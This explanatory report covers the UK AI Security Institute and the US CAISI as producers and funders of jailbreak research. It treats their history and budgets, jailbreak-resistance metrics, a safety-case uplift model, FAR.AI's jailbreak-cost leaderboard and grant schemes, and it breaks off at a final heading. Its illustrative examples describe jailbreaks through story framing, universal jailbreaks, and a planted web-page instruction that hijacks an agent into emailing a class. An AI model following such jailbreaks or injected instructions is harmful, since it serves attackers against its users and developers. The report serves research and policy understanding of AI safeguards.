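# Government AI safety institutes as funders and producers of jailbreak research

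## Jailbreaks and the two government institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began the same month, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced it in June 2025. Both countries' institutes work mainly on the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model. Much of their work is jailbreaking, which means finding words that make a model give out what its developer trained it to withhold.

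### Jailbreaks, hijacking and safeguards

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a company has trained an AI homework tutor to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil asks for the solution to an equation, and the tutor refuses. The pupil then asks for a story in which a wizard solves the same equation on a blackboard, line by line, and the tutor writes the story with all the working in it. The pupil has found a wording that the training did not cover, without breaking into a computer or altering any code.

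The definition of a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, which is not fully settled. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, which it built with the American centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran roughly 30 models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use. Those answers are not jailbreaks, because nobody tricked the models into giving them, but they could be just as useful to someone planning a poisoning.

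In *agent hijacking*, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening web pages, reading mail and sending messages. For example, a pupil might ask the homework tutor, now equipped with a browser and an email account, to summarise a page about volcanoes. Someone has planted a line in that page telling any AI that reads it to email the whole class an advertisement for trainers, and the tutor does so, although the pupil asked only for a summary. The user is usually the victim of a hijacking, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Training a model to avoid dangerous subjects gives little protection, because the hijacked action may be something the developer wants the agent to do in other cases, such as sending an email.

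A single jailbreak may be of little use beyond one request. The wizard story gets one equation solved, but tomorrow's essay may need a new trick. A *universal jailbreak* works across many different harmful requests, which reduces the work needed for misuse. Somebody trying to build a weapon has dozens of questions, and more when a step goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are forty questions and that a skilled person needs five hours to find each jailbreak. If every question needed its own jailbreak, the project would take 200 hours of attack work. With a universal jailbreak it would take five, and the ratio grows with the number of questions. The finder can also pass the jailbreak on to people who have no skill at attacking models and need only paste it in.

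*Safeguards* are the measures meant to stop misuse of a model: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Refusals trained into the model are *model-level* safeguards, and the filters and monitoring that a developer places around the model are *system-level* ones. Many filters are *classifiers*, separate models that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs. The homework company could have a classifier check every reply before the pupil sees it and block any that contains a full solution. The wizard story would then get past the tutor's refusal, but the classifier would block the tutor's reply. The pupil would need wording that gets the tutor to give the solution in a form that the classifier misses and a human can still read. System-level safeguards work only when the developer runs the system. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it without the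 developer's filters, which leaves at most the trained refusals.

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times account carried by The Star, describes a session at UK AISI in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused to answer their direct questions, but it eventually gave a detailed answer after they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts.

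That session also shows why an *attack success rate* needs careful reading. The term means the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. If one prompt in 5,000 had worked, the rate per attempt would be 0.02%. The rate per scenario is 100%, because the attack on the anthrax safeguard succeeded. Both figures would be accurate, but the rate per scenario is the one that matters to an attacker who uses a program to send the prompts.

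### The British institute

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small expert team that the British government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who now chairs the institute. According to a New York Times article in The Star, the idea came from a meeting in Downing Street that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

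The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for a government to do this work even though companies have their own red teams. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments could test for national-security dangers, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The second reason has held up better, since a state has people who know whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, and a software company cannot easily find out. The first is harder to defend because the institutes do not share a method themselves. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the differences between British and American testing.

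Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement, which the trade association ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The AI Security Institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its own website still described it as a DSIT directorate in October 2026. But its page on GOV.UK, the government's main website, lists it under the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also announced, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that Leung was stepping back as the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September. Most likely, the institute changed departments during 2026 and its website is out of date.

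The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power. Companies let it test their models by agreement, and its findings are not binding. The Star reported that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These could both be true if companies explain their safety work but not how they train their models. Either way, the companies choose what to show.

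By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Its Red Team carries out the attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, describes the team's three groups. The Misuse group attacks safeguards and builds tools to automate those attacks, the Alignment group looks for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and the Control group tests the measures meant to contain such models. Most salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that some of the staff turned down.

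DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £306 million. It described the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations", though inflation reduces the value of a flat sum every year. Press reports have put the institute's funding at £360 million. The extra £54 million may be money spent before April 2025, but the newspaper gave no breakdown.

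The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This brings the four-year plan to exactly £360 million. That figure was already in print five months earlier, so the match is a coincidence. If the new money is spread over the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

### The American institute

The Biden administration announced US AISI at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST writes technical standards and has no regulatory role. *US AI Safety Institute*, from the unofficial wiki EA Crux Project, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. In August 2024 the institute reached its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

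In June 2025 the Trump administration replaced US AISI with CAISI. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI nevertheless continued to test companies' models. It renegotiated the 2024 agreements to suit the new administration, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

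In late September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly all its published work carries the earlier name.

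According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of American adversaries and represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation. UK AISI's description of its own work includes no similar duty to oppose foreign regulation.

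Congress gave the centre "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) starts from a slightly higher base, proposing to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. In November 2026 an Associated Press report, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), still gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That ratio is consistent with the British institute's £60 million, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. Even if the centre received the proposed $28 million, the British institute would have nearly three times as much, before counting the £120 million.

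The same report calls the American centre tiny and describes staff departures. The centre has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST is also its acting director.

### What the institutes do with attacks

Governments are involved in jailbreaking in several ways, most directly when their own employees carry out attacks. UK AISI's Misuse group does this and shares its findings with the companies, British officials and allied governments. The Star reported that the red team recently took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

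The institutes can also pay or recruit others. UK AISI has more than £15 million for outside research, and in March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for work on subjects including AI misuse. CAISI could not match that because its entire annual allocation is smaller than the British grant money. It worked with Scale AI through a research partnership.

*Pre-deployment testing*, in which outsiders test a model before its public release, requires the developer to grant access. Testers may also want a *helpful-only model*, a version with its refusals removed. If an ordinary model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, its safeguards may have held or it may lack the information, and the helpful-only version helps testers tell which. A government connection can secure access that university researchers don't get. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model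 from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institutes don't need special access to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

UK AISI released its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, amid a dispute over White House control. Publishing can put an institute's access to models at risk, because a company that dislikes what the institute publishes can withhold its next model, and no law in either country prevents this.

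### Timeline

- 2023: The British government sets up the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: Sunak announces the UK AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park, and the United States announces its own.
- August 2024: US AISI announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- February 2025: The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- March 2025: The AI Security Institute's £5 million Challenge Fund opens.
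- June 2025: CAISI replaces US AISI. In London, the Spending Review assigns UK AISI £240 million.
- May 2026: CAISI adds testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- August 2026: The White House completes a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
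- September–October 2026: Trump orders the change to "Super Intelligence", and CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- October 2026: The British Budget adds £120 million for UK AISI.

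## How the UK institute measures resistance to jailbreaks

UK AISI's first published test results, in May 2024, reported how often models complied with harmful requests. Under attack, the models complied with almost all the requests, so the compliance rate did not distinguish poorly defended models from well defended ones. The institute has since switched to measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure does distinguish between models, but outsiders can hardly check it.

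### The compliance rates of May 2024

The AI Security Institute ran these tests in April 2024 on five publicly available models, which it identified by colour instead of name. It published safeguard results for four of them (Red, Purple, Blue and Green).

UK AISI asked each model two sets of harmful questions, one from the public benchmark HarmBench and one that the institute wrote itself and kept private. The private questions were about dangerous capabilities, and hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to ask them. The testers asked each question plainly, then asked it again as part of a basic attack, which either pasted the question into a fixed template or used a few automated steps to write a prompt around it. They used one attack per model, tuned it on a small batch of questions and measured it on a different batch, so that the result would not depend on a few questions that the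 attack happened to suit.

An automated grader judged whether each answer complied, and human experts also graded some answers. The institute reported two compliance figures, one based on the model's first answer and a higher one based on the most compliant of five.

Without an attack, most of the models complied with few of the questions, although Green answered up to 28% of the private harmful ones. Under attack, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question in both sets.

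A model may comply with a request for information about a nerve agent but give a wrong answer, which would be of little use to a poisoner. The institute had no answer key for its harmful questions, so it measured correctness on harmless questions about similar subjects, with and without the jailbreak attack. Correctness did not fall substantially. This is decent evidence that the attacks left the models' general competence intact, but it does not establish that the harmful answers were correct, because a model might answer harmless chemistry questions correctly and harmful ones incorrectly.

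The larger problem was that the compliance rate had reached its ceiling. If a developer had made its model ten times harder to break, the model would still have scored close to 100% as long as the institute's attack eventually worked. UK AISI said at the time that it wanted better measures of whether real users would find a given attack, and that its results gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

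### From test results to a safety case

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers to test their own safeguards. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. If its usage policy forbids cyber-attacks, for example, the safeguards must stop users from carrying them out with the model. The developer then lists its safeguards, including any that keep people from getting access at all and any that keep the other safeguards effective as attacks change. Next, it collects evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks, and has outsiders either gather some of this evidence or review it. It also plans repeat tests, because a new jailbreak may defeat a safeguard that worked at release. Finally, it explains in writing why all this is enough.

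The five steps do not define how much resistance would be enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, addresses what a developer should measure and what level of it would justify releasing a model. The institute answered with a worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which its researchers wrote with others from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence.

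The main claim in this one is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not add more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. The developer is imaginary and so is its assistant, which could give real help with some unspecified attack if nothing held it back. The people it might help are novices, meaning individuals with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. To support the main claim, the developer has to argue that

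- the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm;
- its tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work;
- it will correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk starts to approach the threshold; and
- the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer.

Most of the testing checks the claim that the developer has not overstated its safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that a novice on this route would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots the number of requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the hours spent. It grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same assistant's answer without safeguards. Evasive or garbled replies therefore score low, which addresses one weakness of a plain compliance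 rate.

The red-teamers have to be better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire them for their track record, pay them large sums for success and make sure that they own no shares in the company. Losing accounts would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks, so in the main test the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to a red-teamer's score whenever a real user would have been banned. A different team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

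The developer now knows roughly how long evasion takes, but not whether that is long enough to put anyone off. Clymer and colleagues answer this with what they call an *uplift model*. Experts estimate the number of attempts in a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long people are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time when there is no assistant. Tests of the assistant's abilities give a second curve, *p*_pre(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* with an assistant that has no safeguards. The safeguards stretch that curve. Suppose a user of the unprotected assistant gets *Q* requests answered in a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards the same requests take an extra time *E*(*r*), which the red-teamers' results supply. The user still reaches the same chance of success, only later:

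*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

The yearly risk is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success, averaged over how long different people persist. The assistant's uplift is this risk minus the risk in a world where nobody has the assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains *p*_pre, which must be a slip, since the uplift with safeguards could then never be above zero.)

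### The argument in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt the attack, and each success does £100 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after 50 days and the other half after 100. Without the assistant, they have a 1% chance of success after 50 days and a 2% chance after 100. If they make one request a day to an unprotected assistant, their chance of success rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, to 10% after 50 days and 20% after 100. The developer will release the assistant only if doing so adds no more than £20 million a year in expected damage.

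Without the assistant, the average chance of success is 1.5%, so the expected damage is 10 × £100 million × 1.5%, or £15 million a year. With the unprotected assistant, the average chance rises to 15% and the expected damage to £150 million a year. The unprotected assistant adds £135 million a year in expected damage, so the developer can't release it.

Now suppose the safeguards force users to spend four days finding a separate jailbreak for every request, so each day's worth of help takes five days to get. Someone who persists for 50 days gets ten days' worth of help and has a 2% chance of success, and someone who persists for 100 days has a 4% chance. The expected damage is £30 million, of which the assistant adds £15 million, so the developer can go ahead.

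A universal jailbreak gives a very different result, because the user has to find it only once. If that takes 20 days, a person who persists for 50 days gets 30 days of full help.

| Situation | Chance of success after 50 days | Chance after 100 days | Expected damage a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | £15m | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 20% | £150m | £135m |
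| Four days of evasion for every request | 2% | 4% | £30m | £15m |
| One universal jailbreak, found in 20 days | 6% | 16% | £110m | £95m |
| One universal jailbreak, found in 1 day | 9.8% | 19.8% | £148m | £133m |

The bottom row shows that one working day spent on a universal jailbreak makes almost no difference to a project that lasts months. If a novice could find one that quickly, or download one, the safeguards would have to work instead through account bans or the developer's speed in blocking the jailbreak, neither of which the example includes.

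Clymer and colleagues consider the speed of repair by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the attackers still had a lot of work to do, so a developer that reacted within a month would be in time. This reasoning fails for attacks that take a few days or need only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave those as an open problem.

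The model's inputs are much less certain than its algebra. Hardly anyone can know how many people will attempt a rare and terrible crime in a given year, or how many weeks they will try before giving up. The numbers come from surveys of experts, and for several claims in the safety case "expert assessment" is the only evidence. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, whereas a well-known jailbreak might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. To compensate, they choose cautious values, though they concede that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. The model is more convincing for comparing safeguards than for estimating harm in pounds or lives.

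### From minutes to hours

AISI published its first such measurements on 18 December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of tests. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the attackers were getting real information rather than compliant but useless answers.

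The best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, which the institute calls Model A and Model B. The red team tried to get both to answer requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak Model A, because a publicly known attack worked on it. Model B took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute's "40x" figure is the approximate ratio of these two times. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one used on Model B.

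UK AISI credits the improvement to deliberate work by companies, which trained models to reason about safety rules before answering, added classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and searched for universal jailbreaks so they could block them quickly. There is only weak evidence that smarter models are better at resisting jailbreaks simply because they are smarter, as some researchers had hoped. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their robustness to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

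Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at the institute, Xander Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models also varied by company, with some taking around thirty minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. Open-weight models were quick to jailbreak because an attacker can easily remove even the trained refusals. The institute also found that a model would answer some malicious requests within a defended subject without any jailbreak.

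The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gave a simpler account, saying the rise from minutes to hours happened "between model generations" and calling it "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That wording suggests a general advance, but the evidence comes from one pair of systems tested on one subject, and the institute did not say whether the same company made both. A different pair could have shown almost no progress, as UK AISI acknowledged when it wrote that the trend looks fast or slow depending on what one measures. This matters because the government meant the findings to inform policy, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

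In May 2026, The Star reported a six-hour attack on a ChatGPT model. The newspaper did not name the version, but it was very probably GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card for that model, which describes its testing, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

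The seven-hour figure was for biology and the later six-hour figure was for hacking, on what may well be different companies' models, so the difference does not show that safeguards got slightly worse. If anything, the six-hour figure is encouraging, because Davies had put the time for harms outside biology at about ten minutes for one earlier model. The companies may have begun to defend against hacking as carefully as against biological weapons, but one result for one model is weak evidence of that.

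UK AISI argues that safeguards are worth having even if they don't keep every attacker out. An ability that only the most advanced models have this year will be cheap to reproduce later, and some of the people who reproduce it will not add safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone the time when the ability becomes easy to misuse, which gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing the software that hackers would attack. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Its length depends on how strong the safeguards are and how quickly other developers catch up.

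### What the hours leave out

Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. One difficulty is that it measures different things in different cases. For Model A, it was the time an expert took to find and apply someone else's attack, excluding the time the inventor had spent, whereas for Model B it was the time an expert took to make a new one. If the expert then published that jailbreak, the next person could break Model B in minutes too, at least until the developer blocked it. The seven hours are therefore an estimate of how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, but the risk to the public depends heavily on how easily other people can reuse it.

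The attackers' methods also change from year to year. Davies said that whenever the defenders had made progress, his team had come up with more sophisticated methods. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an expert might need only seven hours to break a system that would have taken weeks in 2025. The published times could therefore stay level while safeguards improved, or fall without any safeguard getting weaker.

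It is also unclear how far the times apply to an ordinary attacker, because developers grant the red team its access. UK AISI notes that it sometimes tests models before release, or with different safeguards from the public version's. An outsider might face account bans that the testers did not, or might find the public version easier to break.

The Trends Report also gives only one time for each of the two systems and doesn't indicate how much it would vary between experts. Another member of the team might have needed three hours for Model B, or twenty. Clymer and colleagues had asked for a separate curve for every red-teamer, showing how many requests each had fulfilled over time. Those curves would show whether seven hours was typical and whether the jailbreak kept working over a long series of requests, which matters much more to somebody building a weapon than the time of the first breakthrough.

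Outsiders cannot check these results because the institute withholds the names of the models, the attacks and the details of its high-risk tests. It has good reason to, since a public list of the models that are easiest to jailbreak for biological weapons would help people who want to build such weapons. But withholding the names also spares companies with poor safeguards from embarrassment, and their customers cannot tell which models are poorly protected.

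### FAR.AI's price list

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) name the models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak rather than the hours an expert needs to find one.

The institute's researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The test set had 360 harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers tested each attack on a few requests first and ran only those that did well on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded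 on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

The tests took place in two separate weeks, beginning on 29 June and 13 July 2026. For the four companies' leading models, Timm and colleagues report the following:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
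| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

These figures agree with UK AISI's finding that robustness varies enormously between companies. They also show how much any such measure depends on the attacker. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose from the same building blocks. The institute's times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the red-teaming.

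An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. Compared with human judgements on 600 examples, it wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors fell evenly across all requests, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of them would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, the grader missed 33% of successes. FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 with expert guidance and none for Grok 4.5. This looks like a real improvement, but because the grader missed so many successes in biology, some universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may have gone uncounted.

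The leaderboard is least informative about the best defended models. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out methods that adjust to a model's replies, including UK AISI's automated one, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any field, only a few months after UK AISI had found one for hacking in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between, so the vulnerability may have been fixed, or FAR.AI's simpler attacks may have been unable to find it. Timm and colleagues say that surviving their tests does not make a model secure. They present the tests as a minimum standard, and failing them is more informative than passing.

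They also warn that a terrorist could try other models if one refuses to help. This is a problem for the safety case because a developer counts only the harm that its assistant adds to a world without it. If a rival's equally capable model is already easy to jailbreak, much of that harm is possible anyway. In the example above, a rival that behaved like the unprotected assistant would raise the expected damage to £150 million before the new assistant appeared. The new assistant would then add little or no harm, so its developer could meet the £20 million threshold without any safeguards.

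## UK grants for outside researchers

UK AISI also pays people outside government to do research. Since 2024 it has opened three grant schemes worth about £36 million so far, partly funded by companies, foundations and other governments. Probably less than 5% of the money went to finding new jailbreaks or hijacking attacks. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact share because the institute does not appear to have published the awards of the Challenge Fund, the scheme most likely to have paid for such work.

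### The three schemes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £8.5m, with £4m for the first phase | £5m | £27m, including partners' money |
| Size of each award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1m |
| Awards | 20 | No public list | 60 |
| Who could lead a project | UK universities, companies and other organisations | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
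| Purpose | Protecting society from the effects of AI | Open problems in AI safety and security | Keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions |

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the Systemic Safety Grants at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, uses "systemic safety" to mean preparing the hospitals, courts, banks and power grids that will use AI models. It contrasts this with model safety, which means making the models themselves less dangerous, for instance by testing them for harmful abilities. Most jailbreak research therefore fell outside the scheme's scope. Project leaders had to be based in Britain, but up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad.

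The grants drew more than 300 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20 in April 2025. Twenty grants of £200,000 would total £4 million, the amount Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave for the first phase. The government had set aside the other £4.5 million for later phases.

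The Challenge Fund had a wider remit. The institute named four priority areas for it: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience (*AISI Challenge Fund*, in the research funding database ResearchConnect). Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's contract notices website, Contracts Finder (2025).

The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three and the only one with money from AI companies. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute did not say how much of the total was British public money. It had received more than 800 applications and planned a second round for the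 summer. By August 2026, the institute was telling applicants on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### What the institute wanted researchers to study

Six days after it opened the Challenge Fund, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its priorities for safeguards in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which described three problems.

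- People may misuse a model that its developer hosts.
- Somebody other than the user may take control of a model. Agent hijacking is one way to do this. Another is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns.
- People may misuse open-weight models.

All three are problems of defence, but solving them requires attacks to test the solutions. The AI Security Institute made this more explicit in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, where it planned to develop "stronger attacks to stress-test defences" and preferred attacks that developers could build into their defences. For instance, a program that writes thousands of new jailbreaks also produces training data for a classifier. The institute also wanted to know whether some kinds of defence have limits that no improvement can remove, a question attackers are well placed to answer. An applicant could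 therefore propose an attack, but had a better case if it would help somebody build or judge a defence.

In 2024 the institute held workshops at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where participants listed unsolved problems in AI security. Two of the four subjects were malicious use of models that anyone can download and malicious use of models that developers keep behind their own filters. The institute used the list in choosing its priorities for joint research, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement*.

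Before the Challenge Fund, according to that page, outside academics proposed four- to six-month projects on safeguards or testing methods, refined them with the institute's researchers and sometimes received money or computing time. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, worked with the institute on *unlearning*, which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model without damaging its other abilities. The Challenge Fund gave such work a budget and a formal application process, and the institute's staff stayed closely involved.

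### One application to the Challenge Fund

Suppose a university group wants £150,000 for a ten-month project to find out whether a hijacker can get past the monitors that companies use to watch their AI agents.

The group first submits an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which is a short outline of the project. The institute decides within two to four weeks whether to invite a full application. This is the stage at which the institute has the most influence over what gets studied. It welcomed proposals outside its priority areas, but a group that needs money will naturally choose one of them. When the fund had been open for about three months and more than a hundred groups had applied, the institute revised the list of priority areas to bring it closer to its new research agenda, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

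If the institute likes the outline, it assigns the group a research sponsor, who works with them on the full proposal, typically for two weeks. The sponsor might suggest a more realistic agent, a different measure of success, or leaving out an attack that would be too dangerous to publish. This advice may well improve the project, since the institute's staff have broken safeguards that few academics get to test. But the group can hardly treat it as optional, because the sponsor's employer will soon decide on the grant.

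The AI Security Institute handled this problem more carefully in the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a panel independent of the assigned sponsors to assess full applications. The institute's *Grants* page, which sets out the Challenge Fund's stages, mentions no such separation.

The institute then decides within four weeks which of the finished proposals to fund. It judges their likely impact and whether the research would happen without the grant, so the group must argue that its project is important and that nobody else will pay for it.

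A successful group signs a funding agreement and meets the institute within two weeks to start work. The group then attends regular progress meetings and reports on its spending and results. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the group has reported on its milestones. For example, a group could spend £15,000 in the first month before it receives any money.

Milestones give the institute influence over changes of plan. Suppose the group has agreed to compare five monitors, but discovers in the fourth month that they fail for an unexpected reason. If it wanted to spend the rest of the grant studying that reason, it would probably have to ask the institute to change the milestones, or else finish a comparison that no longer seems worthwhile.

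Under the original terms of the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), the institute would normally have paid only after approving a final report at the end of the project. The group would have had to find the whole £150,000 itself and risk not getting it back. The institute switched to monthly payments to help small organisations with cash flow. The change also made researchers more independent of the institute, because a disagreement late in the project now threatens a month or two of funding instead of the entire grant.

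### How much money reached attack research

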